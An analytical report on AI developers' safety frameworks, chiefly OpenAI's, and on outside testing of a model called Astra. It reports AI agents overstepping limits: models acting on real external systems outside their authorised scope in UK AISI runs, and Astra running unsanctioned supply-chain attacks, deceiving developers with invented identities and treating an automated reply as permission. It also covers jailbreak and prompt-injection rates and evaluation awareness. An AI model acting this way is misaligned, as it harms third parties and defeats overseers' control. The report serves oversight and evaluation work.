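The strictest sentence on cyber in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI, once a model reaches Critical, to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The trigger and the required action are clear, but OpenAI writes the standard itself, and the framework does not require it to publish the standard or have anyone else approve it. The 2025 version sets out controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical.

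On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and continued the rest. Eleven days later, it still described the update to the framework as something to come.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its rule, because even an outsider who has read every published document can't tell whether the halt clause ever applied. "Cannot rule out" may not count as reaching the threshold. An expectation that the company will update a document is not a promise to do so. OpenAI may also have specified a Critical standard internally that same week, which would have ended the halt almost as soon as it began.

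The trigger is also open to dispute. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that this model appeared to have already met the definition of Critical.

Other duties in the framework depend on OpenAI's judgment. It will arrange outside stress tests of its safeguards "if we deem" that a deployment warrants them and if "high quality third-party testing is available". OpenAI decides whether these conditions are met, so it could go for years without an outside test and not breach the framework. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to review each covered launch, but the company's leadership can also decide without it. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision",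 but it may redact or summarise this, so it is hard to call the thin account of the Astra decision a breach.

In its framework, OpenAI commits to privately setting a measure of effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard it selects. If OpenAI follows this process, it has the kind of standard that Stelling and colleagues looked for and didn't find. The public document gives only examples of what OpenAI might measure, such as the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, and no figures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, called the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

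One clause is more specific than the rest. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. If a leak showed that OpenAI had lowered its requirements for this reason without announcing it, that would clearly be a breach.

### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's wording

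Google DeepMind's framework uses more permissive language, at least in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it doesn't define the risk or the harm. The framework lists measures that the response "may include" when a model crosses a threshold for misuse, which includes cyberattacks. The company may also update its safety cases "if deemed necessary", so it could skip both the measures and the updates without breaking its commitments.

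The same framework is far more specific about protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind ties its capability levels to security levels drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation, so outsiders can look up what each level requires. But in the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind says only that stronger security is "recommended".

Anthropic's old policy, in force until February 2026, made firmer promises but used vague terms in them. Its standard for deployments at the third safety level covered catastrophic misuse in general, with no separate wording for cyber. The standard required that attackers be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" get dangerous information from "generally accessible systems". If a jailbreak works one time in five, people can disagree about whether it works consistently. A model released only to vetted customers, as Claude Mythos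 was two months after the policy lapsed, is arguably not generally accessible, so the standard might not have covered it. The policy also required Anthropic to write down in advance what evidence would show that a deployment was staying within the accepted risk, a duty that is much more testable.

The best-known promise in Anthropic's old policy was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version had dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

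The old pledge had an exception too. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. But checking the old pledge mainly meant judging whether Anthropic's own safeguards were adequate, and the evidence for that was inside one company. Checking the new condition would also require knowing how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends on unreleased models at several companies, and how large a lead counts as "significant".

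The new policy is harder to check than the old one, whether or not it is wise. There is a reasonable argument for the change. A company that stops alone may hand its lead to less careful rivals, and a pledge it doesn't expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it.

A company can also replace a commitment rather than break it, and a review that compares its conduct with its current policy will then find nothing wrong. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final version came out in August without those thresholds, so anyone who read only that version would not know they had existed.

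A public record of changes helps outsiders spot a breach. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its justifications, within 30 days of making them. This commitment is fairly testable, although OpenAI decides which changes are material and may explain a change after already relying on it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best test so far of whether a breach would show came on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the threshold and treated it as High as a precaution.

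Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's complaint five days later. The group said that a High cyber rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, which it did not appear to have put in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

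The argument depends on one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the column on the risks of a High cyber model, the Framework warns that a model able to get round OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's oversight. In the next column, it lists the required safeguards, including High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". That entry does not mention autonomy.

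| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | A High cyber rating | A High cyber rating together with long-range autonomy |
| What OpenAI had to show for GPT-5.3-Codex | That the safeguards were in place | That the model lacked long-range autonomy |
| Who can see whether the trigger has occurred | Anyone, because OpenAI publishes the rating | OpenAI, from its own tests and expert judgment |

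The Midas Project's reading is more natural. The condition about autonomy helps explain how the harm might happen, and OpenAI did not repeat it where it stated the requirement. Calvin said the text did not look ambiguous to him. But OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards are described as "risk-specific" in their column heading, which suggests that each one addresses a risk in the column beside it. Misalignment safeguards most obviously address the risk that involves autonomy.

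A second table leaves this unclear. In the row on long-range autonomy, under the column heading "Potential response", OpenAI says it will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. That could mean every High model, or only High models that also have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute. Its framework lets it answer concerns about misalignment by arguing that a model can't do severe harm on its own, and its evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex was of that kind. The company could have accepted that the requirement applied and met it by making this argument in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. Instead, it used the evidence to argue that the requirement did not apply.

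OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this capability and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also applied a different standard of proof to each capability. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because the tests had not demonstrated any. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

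Still, the Midas Project could not have proved a breach from public documents. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI does not define, and outsiders can't see how many of its employees were using the model or for what. The group said OpenAI had broken a California law, but the state's attorney general, whose office enforces that law, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

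Since May, OpenAI has presented the Frontier Governance Framework as its compliance document for that law. The framework rates cyber capability and loss of control on separate scales, and no clause makes misalignment safeguards depend on a model's cyber tier. A watchdog making the same complaint about a new model would therefore have no equivalent sentence to quote.

### Do developers need this much discretion?

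Developers can reasonably argue for keeping their commitments flexible, because threats change faster than policies and a threshold that looks strict one year can be meaningless the next. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that a successor scored 76 percent in November. A threshold tied to that exercise would have needed replacing within months.

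A precise rule can also commit a lab to a bad method. OpenAI used to judge its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards on. In 2025 it dropped that approach as "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. If it had bound itself to the old method for five years, it would have had to keep judging models by a test it considered flawed. A precise target can also encourage weak testing, since a company that promises a jailbreak rate below 1 percent has a reason to choose easy jailbreaks.

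These are good reasons to let a company change its tests, but much weaker reasons to leave out who decides, by when, or what the company will publish, because new attack techniques rarely affect those. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 90 percent for that. Naver could keep to that schedule even if it changed its tests.

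The same freedom lets a company drop duties that outsiders might have valued. In the revision that replaced the flawed method, OpenAI also gave safety drills lower priority, arguing that continuous red-teaming would be more durable. That may be true, but whether a drill took place is a yes-or-no question, while a company can describe almost any amount of testing as continuous.

Legal risk gives developers another reason to be vague. If a law penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, each precise commitment adds legal risk, so the company with the vaguest framework faces the least. Developers can fairly object to that incentive, but it does not make vague commitments more useful to the people who rely on them.

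Labs can also change precise rules. OpenAI could have replaced the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios reported in December that the company was already planning as if each new model might reach High in cyber, so OpenAI had about two months' warning that the sentence would soon matter. If OpenAI had published its interpretation in January, the Midas Project might still have attacked the change as a weakening of the framework, but it could have done so before the model's release.

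## What can outside testers find out?

Even when a plan's wording is too vague to test, anyone can sign up for the product and test its safeguards. An ordinary account gives a researcher access to the production configuration, which many specialists with better access never test. One reproducible jailbreak refutes a claim that the safeguards block a certain kind of request. A researcher can also measure how often the safeguards refuse legitimate defensive work, for instance by sending 200 routine requests to repair memory errors and counting the refusals.

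It is much harder to show that a weakness doesn't exist, partly because the company's safeguards get in the way of the test.

### Obstacles to testing the live product

OpenAI says in the Astra system card that it may act against accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits together or search for vulnerabilities at scale. A researcher who sends the same forbidden request hundreds of times can look much like one of those accounts. If OpenAI bans the account, the test ends. If it moves the account to a stricter configuration instead, the test can continue, but the results no longer describe the configuration the researcher set out to test.

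Suppose a researcher gets harmful help in 20 of the first 100 attempts and in none of the next 200. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness for everyone, or it may have tightened the safeguards only for this researcher's account. A researcher who doesn't know about the change will pool all 300 attempts and publish a failure rate of 6.7 percent, although the rate was 20 percent before the change and zero after it.

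The product can also change from week to week without notice. OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds vary by product and will keep evolving. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication depends on stable access to the same model, which ordinary customers rarely have.

They also explain why testing the public product is a poor way to measure how dangerous the underlying model is. The safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and limits on requests can leave a tester with too few results to be statistically meaningful. If the model returns an exploit that doesn't work, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the skill or its training led it to leave out the dangerous part.

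Uninvited testers also take a legal risk. To test a safeguard properly, they usually have to make requests that the terms of use forbid. Running the resulting exploit on someone else's server may be a crime, whatever the researcher intended.

### How much a clean result proves

Even if the researcher avoids all these problems and gets 300 refusals out of 300, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 percent.

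If each attempt has the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance that none of n attempts gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none does, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 attempts, 3/n is 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three and say that the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

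| Attempts, all refused | Failure rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate | The same for 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. Making 10,000 attacks with automated tools may be easier for a criminal group than collecting 30,000 clean results is for a university, particularly since OpenAI may ban the university's accounts partway through.

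Small failure rates matter most for agents that read a lot of untrusted material, any of which may contain a prompt injection (instructions planted by an attacker). OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, averaged over queries. If an agent encounters 300 such attacks and each independently has a 0.21 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9979³⁰⁰, or about 47 percent.

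Real attacks are not independent, though. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes approach, so later attempts may be more likely to work. Once someone finds a jailbreak, it may work on many other requests, and the finder can sell it or post it online. A failure rate measured before the jailbreak was found is then of little use. Account monitoring can have the opposite effect, making the 50th attempt harder than the first.

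The tester's own attempts depend on each other too. Three hundred rewordings of one trick may provide little more evidence than a single attempt, and the rule of three would then give a limit that is far too low.

An outside test of Astra shows how much the assumption matters. Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attack tools, ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker who made 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 0.6 percent, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed about 45 percent of the time. But if 8.5 percent of the scenarios contain a weakness that attackers find quickly and the rest contain none, the success rate would stay at 8.5 percent. OpenAI also plots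 the results after one and ten attempts, which helps readers tell these possibilities apart.

### What testers with special access get

Developers give some outside testers much better access than customers have, but the arrangements vary so widely that "independently tested" means little on its own. Charnock and colleagues divide these differences into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

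With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. The developer may supply a version without refusals or classifiers, so the tester can still see much more than a user of the public product. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations (the signals inside the network as it runs) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes the whole system and lets the tester retrain the model. Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous capability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

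Outside testers who know which attacks the developer has already tried can spend their time on others. Knowing how the developer ran its own tests also lets them judge whether the reported results are misleading.

Outside testers get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

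Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the results |

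The levels are a proposal, based on existing literature and discussions with experts. They are meant to specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

Astra's Critical rating would seem to call for AL2 or AL3, but some of its outside testers had to work quickly with much less. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days and could see its reasoning on two of those days. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI was also short of time and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra when it works as an agent.

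OpenAI says its private red-team firms had "grey-box" access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. That feedback is useful to a tester, but it covers the safeguards, not the model's internals. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, this looks more like black-box access with extra information than grey-box access.

Testers' freedom to publish determines how much of a test the public hears about. It is not one of Charnock and colleagues' three variables, and no company in Stelling and colleagues' study had promised it. In Astra's case, AISI and Irregular, a security firm, published accounts under their own names. The private red-team firms are anonymous, and the public has only OpenAI's summary of their work.

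### The risks of giving testers more

Deeper access has real drawbacks. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or a list of weaknesses in the classifiers, carry know-how from one lab to a rival, or use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to attack someone. Supervising evaluators also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, vetting of personnel and on-site reading rooms.

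That argument is persuasive for documents but less so for a cyber-capable model with its safeguards off, because even an honest evaluator can cause harm by accident.

This happened to AISI in July 2026. AISI is a government research organisation that, like US government testers, tests models by agreement with their developers. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks used to measure hacking ability, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag (hidden data that proves success), and the instructions identified which networks were in scope.

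Some of the agents went outside that scope and acted on real external systems. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" with this setup. He has a point, but the models had been told where they could operate, so the runs still revealed something about them.

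The results provide much less evidence about the other five models. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17. A model that took no unsanctioned actions in 17 runs could still take them in up to 16 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence (the exact version of the rule of three). By October 1, AISI had changed the security of its own evaluations and published an update on the remaining work.

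### Irregular's results and the Critical rating

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. In each challenge, Irregular gives the model a goal and can verify whether the model achieved it, but doesn't plant flaws or prepare a route to the goal. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

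Among its successes, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that worked on the latest release at the time. Someone with network access to a vulnerable server could use the exploit to run commands and read data there. Astra found another flaw in a modern phone that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium, 39 percent of the Hard and none of the seven Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15, 17 and 0 percent, respectively. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't closely match how difficult the challenges were for these models.

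The zero on Elite challenges is also based on only seven cases, so a model that solves up to 35 percent of such challenges could plausibly fail them all.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires attacks on "hardened" targets, and neither company publishes a definition that would show whether the two terms mean the same thing. The definition matters because the two companies tested browsers with different defences. Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, a barrier that contains an attack after it succeeds, so Astra's exploit would not have fully compromised an ordinary copy of the browser. In OpenAI's own test, Astra got past the defences of the official release.

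The failures in Irregular's tests therefore neither contradict nor confirm OpenAI's rating. Astra might have solved more with a bigger budget, and OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. When Astra launched, the evidence that it could break hardened targets came mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. In short exercises, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. This result is relevant to how much damage Astra could do, because defenders who notice a break-in have time to respond.

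Stronger outside evidence for the rating came on December 1, almost three months after the launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no intentional way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

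Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved the simulation in all 11 runs it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies when every run succeeds, so 11 successes out of 11 put GPT-6 Astra's success rate on this network above about 76 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

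This fits the second Critical condition, which concerns novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, better than anything Irregular reported. But AISI had misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended, though no login credentials. The runs show what Astra can do once someone is inside the network. AISI plans a version that also tests getting in from outside.

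### What counted as a "qualifying" jailbreak

Irregular measured what Astra can do. Four private red-team firms, which OpenAI does not name, tested Astra's safeguards. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreaks that met its criteria.

The two criteria are that a jailbreak gets the system to do things OpenAI's policies block and that it leaves the model able to do them well. For cyber, the process screens each jailbreak on part of ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It then uses the full set to measure how much skill the model has lost and how severe the jailbreak is.

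This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, because a jailbreak that yields only broken code is of little use to an attacker. But ExploitBench tests one difficult kind of attack, exploiting a browser engine. A jailbreak that got Astra to write convincing phishing messages, or to plan a route through a company's network, might achieve nothing on that test. OpenAI's summary also gives no figure for how much forbidden help a jailbreak must unlock, or how much skill the model can lose before the jailbreak stops counting.

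The summary doesn't give the number of attempts either, so readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate. No successes in 3,000 varied attempts would be good evidence that the safeguards hold, but 30 attempts without a success would be compatible with a failure rate of 10 percent.

OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks, and their access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies may explain why they succeeded and the firms did not. But OpenAI's jailbreaks might not have met the criteria, or the firms might have tested the system after OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses. If the firms tested the fixed version, the fixes held against four experienced teams, but if they tested the earlier one, all four missed weaknesses that a determined criminal might have found.

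OpenAI has worked with such firms over several launches, so they know its policies and safeguards well and can refine their attacks from one model to the next. They may also hope for another contract, which gives them a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. If OpenAI named the firms, readers could at least ask them whether they agree with its summary.

### What AISI found that OpenAI's decoy test missed

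In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. For example, malicious code in a popular open-source project can reach everyone who installs the next version. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra would carry out such an attack without being asked.

AISI based the scenario on recent incidents. The model receives a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Attacking outside software is not part of the exercise. Other AI models simulate the internet by writing the response to each of Astra's actions, so Astra can't reach any real system. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without intervention.

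Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

OpenAI's decoy test had ranked the models the other way round, with GPT-5.6 Sol attacking the decoys in more than half of cases and Astra in none. Both tests measure whether a model stays within its task when the task is very hard, but OpenAI's decoys were two services around the exercise, while AISI's targets were outside software projects. Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's, and this came to light only because an outside tester used a different scenario.

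OpenAI published AISI's early results in the system card, but in the opening summary it says that Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" without mentioning that an outside test had found attacks beyond that scope.

The early figures differ from the later ones. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, when the instructions didn't mention internet access. The gap between 12 and 29.2 percent is too wide to be chance, so the figures probably come from different scenarios or versions of the test. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which one it is.

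When AISI changed the instructions to forbid internet use more explicitly, the number of violations fell to 2 of 500. This is encouraging for customers, who can write clear limits into their own instructions. But the true rate could be between about 0.05 and 1.4 percent, and a company that runs thousands of such tasks should expect a few violations even if the rate is near the middle of that range.

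Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person reading the request could have refused, so asking first could be a safeguard when someone is watching.

AISI mainly cautions that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. The model often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulated world. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that its environment is simulated, the result is much less alarming. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then attacked real targets.

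### Safeguards off and safeguards on

None of these attack rates measures how often Astra attacks third parties in ordinary use. AISI switched off the classifiers that are meant to block this kind of activity. If the classifiers stopped 95 percent of the attacks that Astra would otherwise complete, the 29.2 percent rate would fall to about 1.5 percent, and if they stopped half, it would fall to about 15 percent. Someone would have to run the same test with the classifiers on to find out which is closer. AISI likewise says that the Zero Energy results don't reflect performance with safeguards on.

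Versions of a model that share a name can behave very differently, so a test of one can be a poor guide to another. OpenAI tested how often Astra completes requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. The standard version completed 2.4 percent of the requests, and a less restricted version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent.

Tests with safeguards off are still necessary. They show what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed or somebody stole it, and they help the developer decide how strong the safeguards must be. Astra won't lose the ability to break into Zero Energy, so that finding remains valid as a minimum measure of what the model can do.

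Testers come closer to answering what most people outside the company want to know when they test a model with its safeguards on. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra on biology requests. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. Astra is rated more dangerous in cyber than in biology, but the nearest equivalent for harmful cyber requests is a statement that four firms found no qualifying jailbreak. The statement includes no rate.

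But results from tests with safeguards on can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI calls jailbreaks an "endemic issue" and thinks any model of this kind probably has some that work across many different requests. An attacker may find one the day after testers find none. The company may also retrain a classifier or change which requests the model refuses, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra after jailbreak resistance fell.

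The product around the model also changes. On September 29, 26 days after launch, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", Astra-powered agents that run continuously. An always-on agent may read far more untrusted material than a chat assistant does, so testers can learn little about it from a jailbreak test in a chat window.

Results that show a safeguard failing can also go out of date. After a researcher publishes a working jailbreak, OpenAI may block it within days, or may block only the published wording. Readers need the date of a test, the model version and the type of account to know what it covered. To learn how many attacks succeed in real use, they would need the company's own records. An assessor working inside the company might see those records, but an outside tester doesn't.

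## Can anyone check who gets the less restricted version?

OpenAI gives approved defenders a version of Astra that refuses much less, so a criminal who lies to get approval faces far fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer.

OpenAI decides who gets the less restricted version through a programme it calls Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak. The programme has had two tiers since August 2026 (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI has trained specifically for security research, including building exploits.

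### From application to removal

Suppose a dental chain hires a freelance tester to attack its booking system and report what she finds. She can apply to Daybreak as an individual, and a security firm can apply for its whole team. OpenAI verifies her identity and asks for legal attestations, which are formal statements about how she will use the model. She needs separate approval for the Red tier, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*.

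She also has to secure her account. From September 1, OpenAI required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. The key is a small device she needs to log in, so a thief needs more than her password. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says that members who haven't turned on its Advanced Account Security setting get the standard version. An approved user could check that rule by turning the setting off.

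Her approval covers only authorised work, so she may attack the dental chain's system but not a competitor's. OpenAI can't easily tell the two apart, because her authorisation is a contract between her and the chain. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention asking to see such contracts.

OpenAI has since tried to narrow this gap. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for Red customers, with monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The monitoring should help if the tester's agent moves from the booking system into the chain's payroll. It helps much less if she lied about who owns the booking system, because the model's actions would then match the authorisation she claimed.

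An honest tester's agent sometimes goes out of bounds. OpenAI ran its decoy test on both generations of its Red models without giving them safety instructions. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 5.51 percent, or about one in 18. Red customers had been using the older model since August. OpenAI was "strongly encouraging" them, but not requiring them, to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent took them.

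It is less clear which safeguards remain after approval. In August, OpenAI wrote that Blue access "removes those guardrails", referring to the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. In the September card, it says its access programmes don't remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk kinds of help. OpenAI may have switched off automatic blocking for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept monitoring, or it may have tightened the rules for Astra. Approved users could find out which requests are still blocked, but they can't see the monitoring.

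Besides its usual enforcement steps, OpenAI can restrict an account's access to advanced cyber capabilities if it suspects misuse. The card's sections on enforcement and trusted access don't say whether a Daybreak member would get a warning, a reason or an appeal.

### What approval unlocks

Daybreak Blue raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4 to 92 percent on proof-of-concept exploits and from 7.4 to 76.9 percent on red-teaming tasks. Astra also completes all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates rise similarly, from 5 to 90 percent on proofs of concept and from 8 to 66 percent on red-teaming.

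Blue access makes a much smaller difference to the most aggressive requests. OpenAI measures these with its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which covers requests to chain exploits, bypass logins, gain higher privileges and so on. Astra fully completes only 3.5 percent of them, even with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 1.5 percent without Blue access and 2.0 percent with it. The refusals largely disappear in the Red tier, where GPT-5.6 Cyber completes 95.0 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Cyber, completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

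The 3.5 percent figure doesn't show how much a determined user can get out of a model. OpenAI describes the test as measuring how often a model will respond, and models that refuse nearly every request in it still build working exploits in another test. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* that Astra's exploit-building results reflect its capabilities with Daybreak Blue access. On ExploitBench, where Astra got a perfect score, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access even beat GPT-5.6 Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns.

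The framing may explain the difference, since an ExploitBench task probably looks more like legitimate research than a bare request for an attack tool does. An approved user with bad intentions could try to make a real target look like an exercise.

OpenAI's own example shows that a Red model may help with a request even when the user gives little information about it. The user asks for a Mac tool that gets around the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, and gives no reason. Malware that steals passwords and logins does the same thing. GPT-5.6 Cyber began to explain how to do it, while the other three versions in OpenAI's comparison refused. A security team might well need such a tool to test its own laptops, but nothing in the prompt shows that the user belongs to one.

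Much of the plan's safety therefore depends on whom OpenAI admits and how quickly it notices a mistake. Suppose it approves 3,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one bad account is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts and approved users who go beyond what they were approved to do.

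### What OpenAI says about admissions

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals are in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The table lists that statement and the company's others in the August announcement and the Astra card, along with what they leave open.

| Fact | What OpenAI says | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
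| Criteria | Applicants need a verified identity, a secure account, an approved use and legal attestations | What disqualifies an applicant, and how OpenAI chose the first testers of Astra's advanced capabilities |
| Number admitted | "Thousands" | The split between Blue and Red, and between individuals and firms |
| Number refused | No figure | Whether OpenAI turns away one applicant in 50 or one in two |
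| Withdrawals | No figure | How often approved users lose access, and why |
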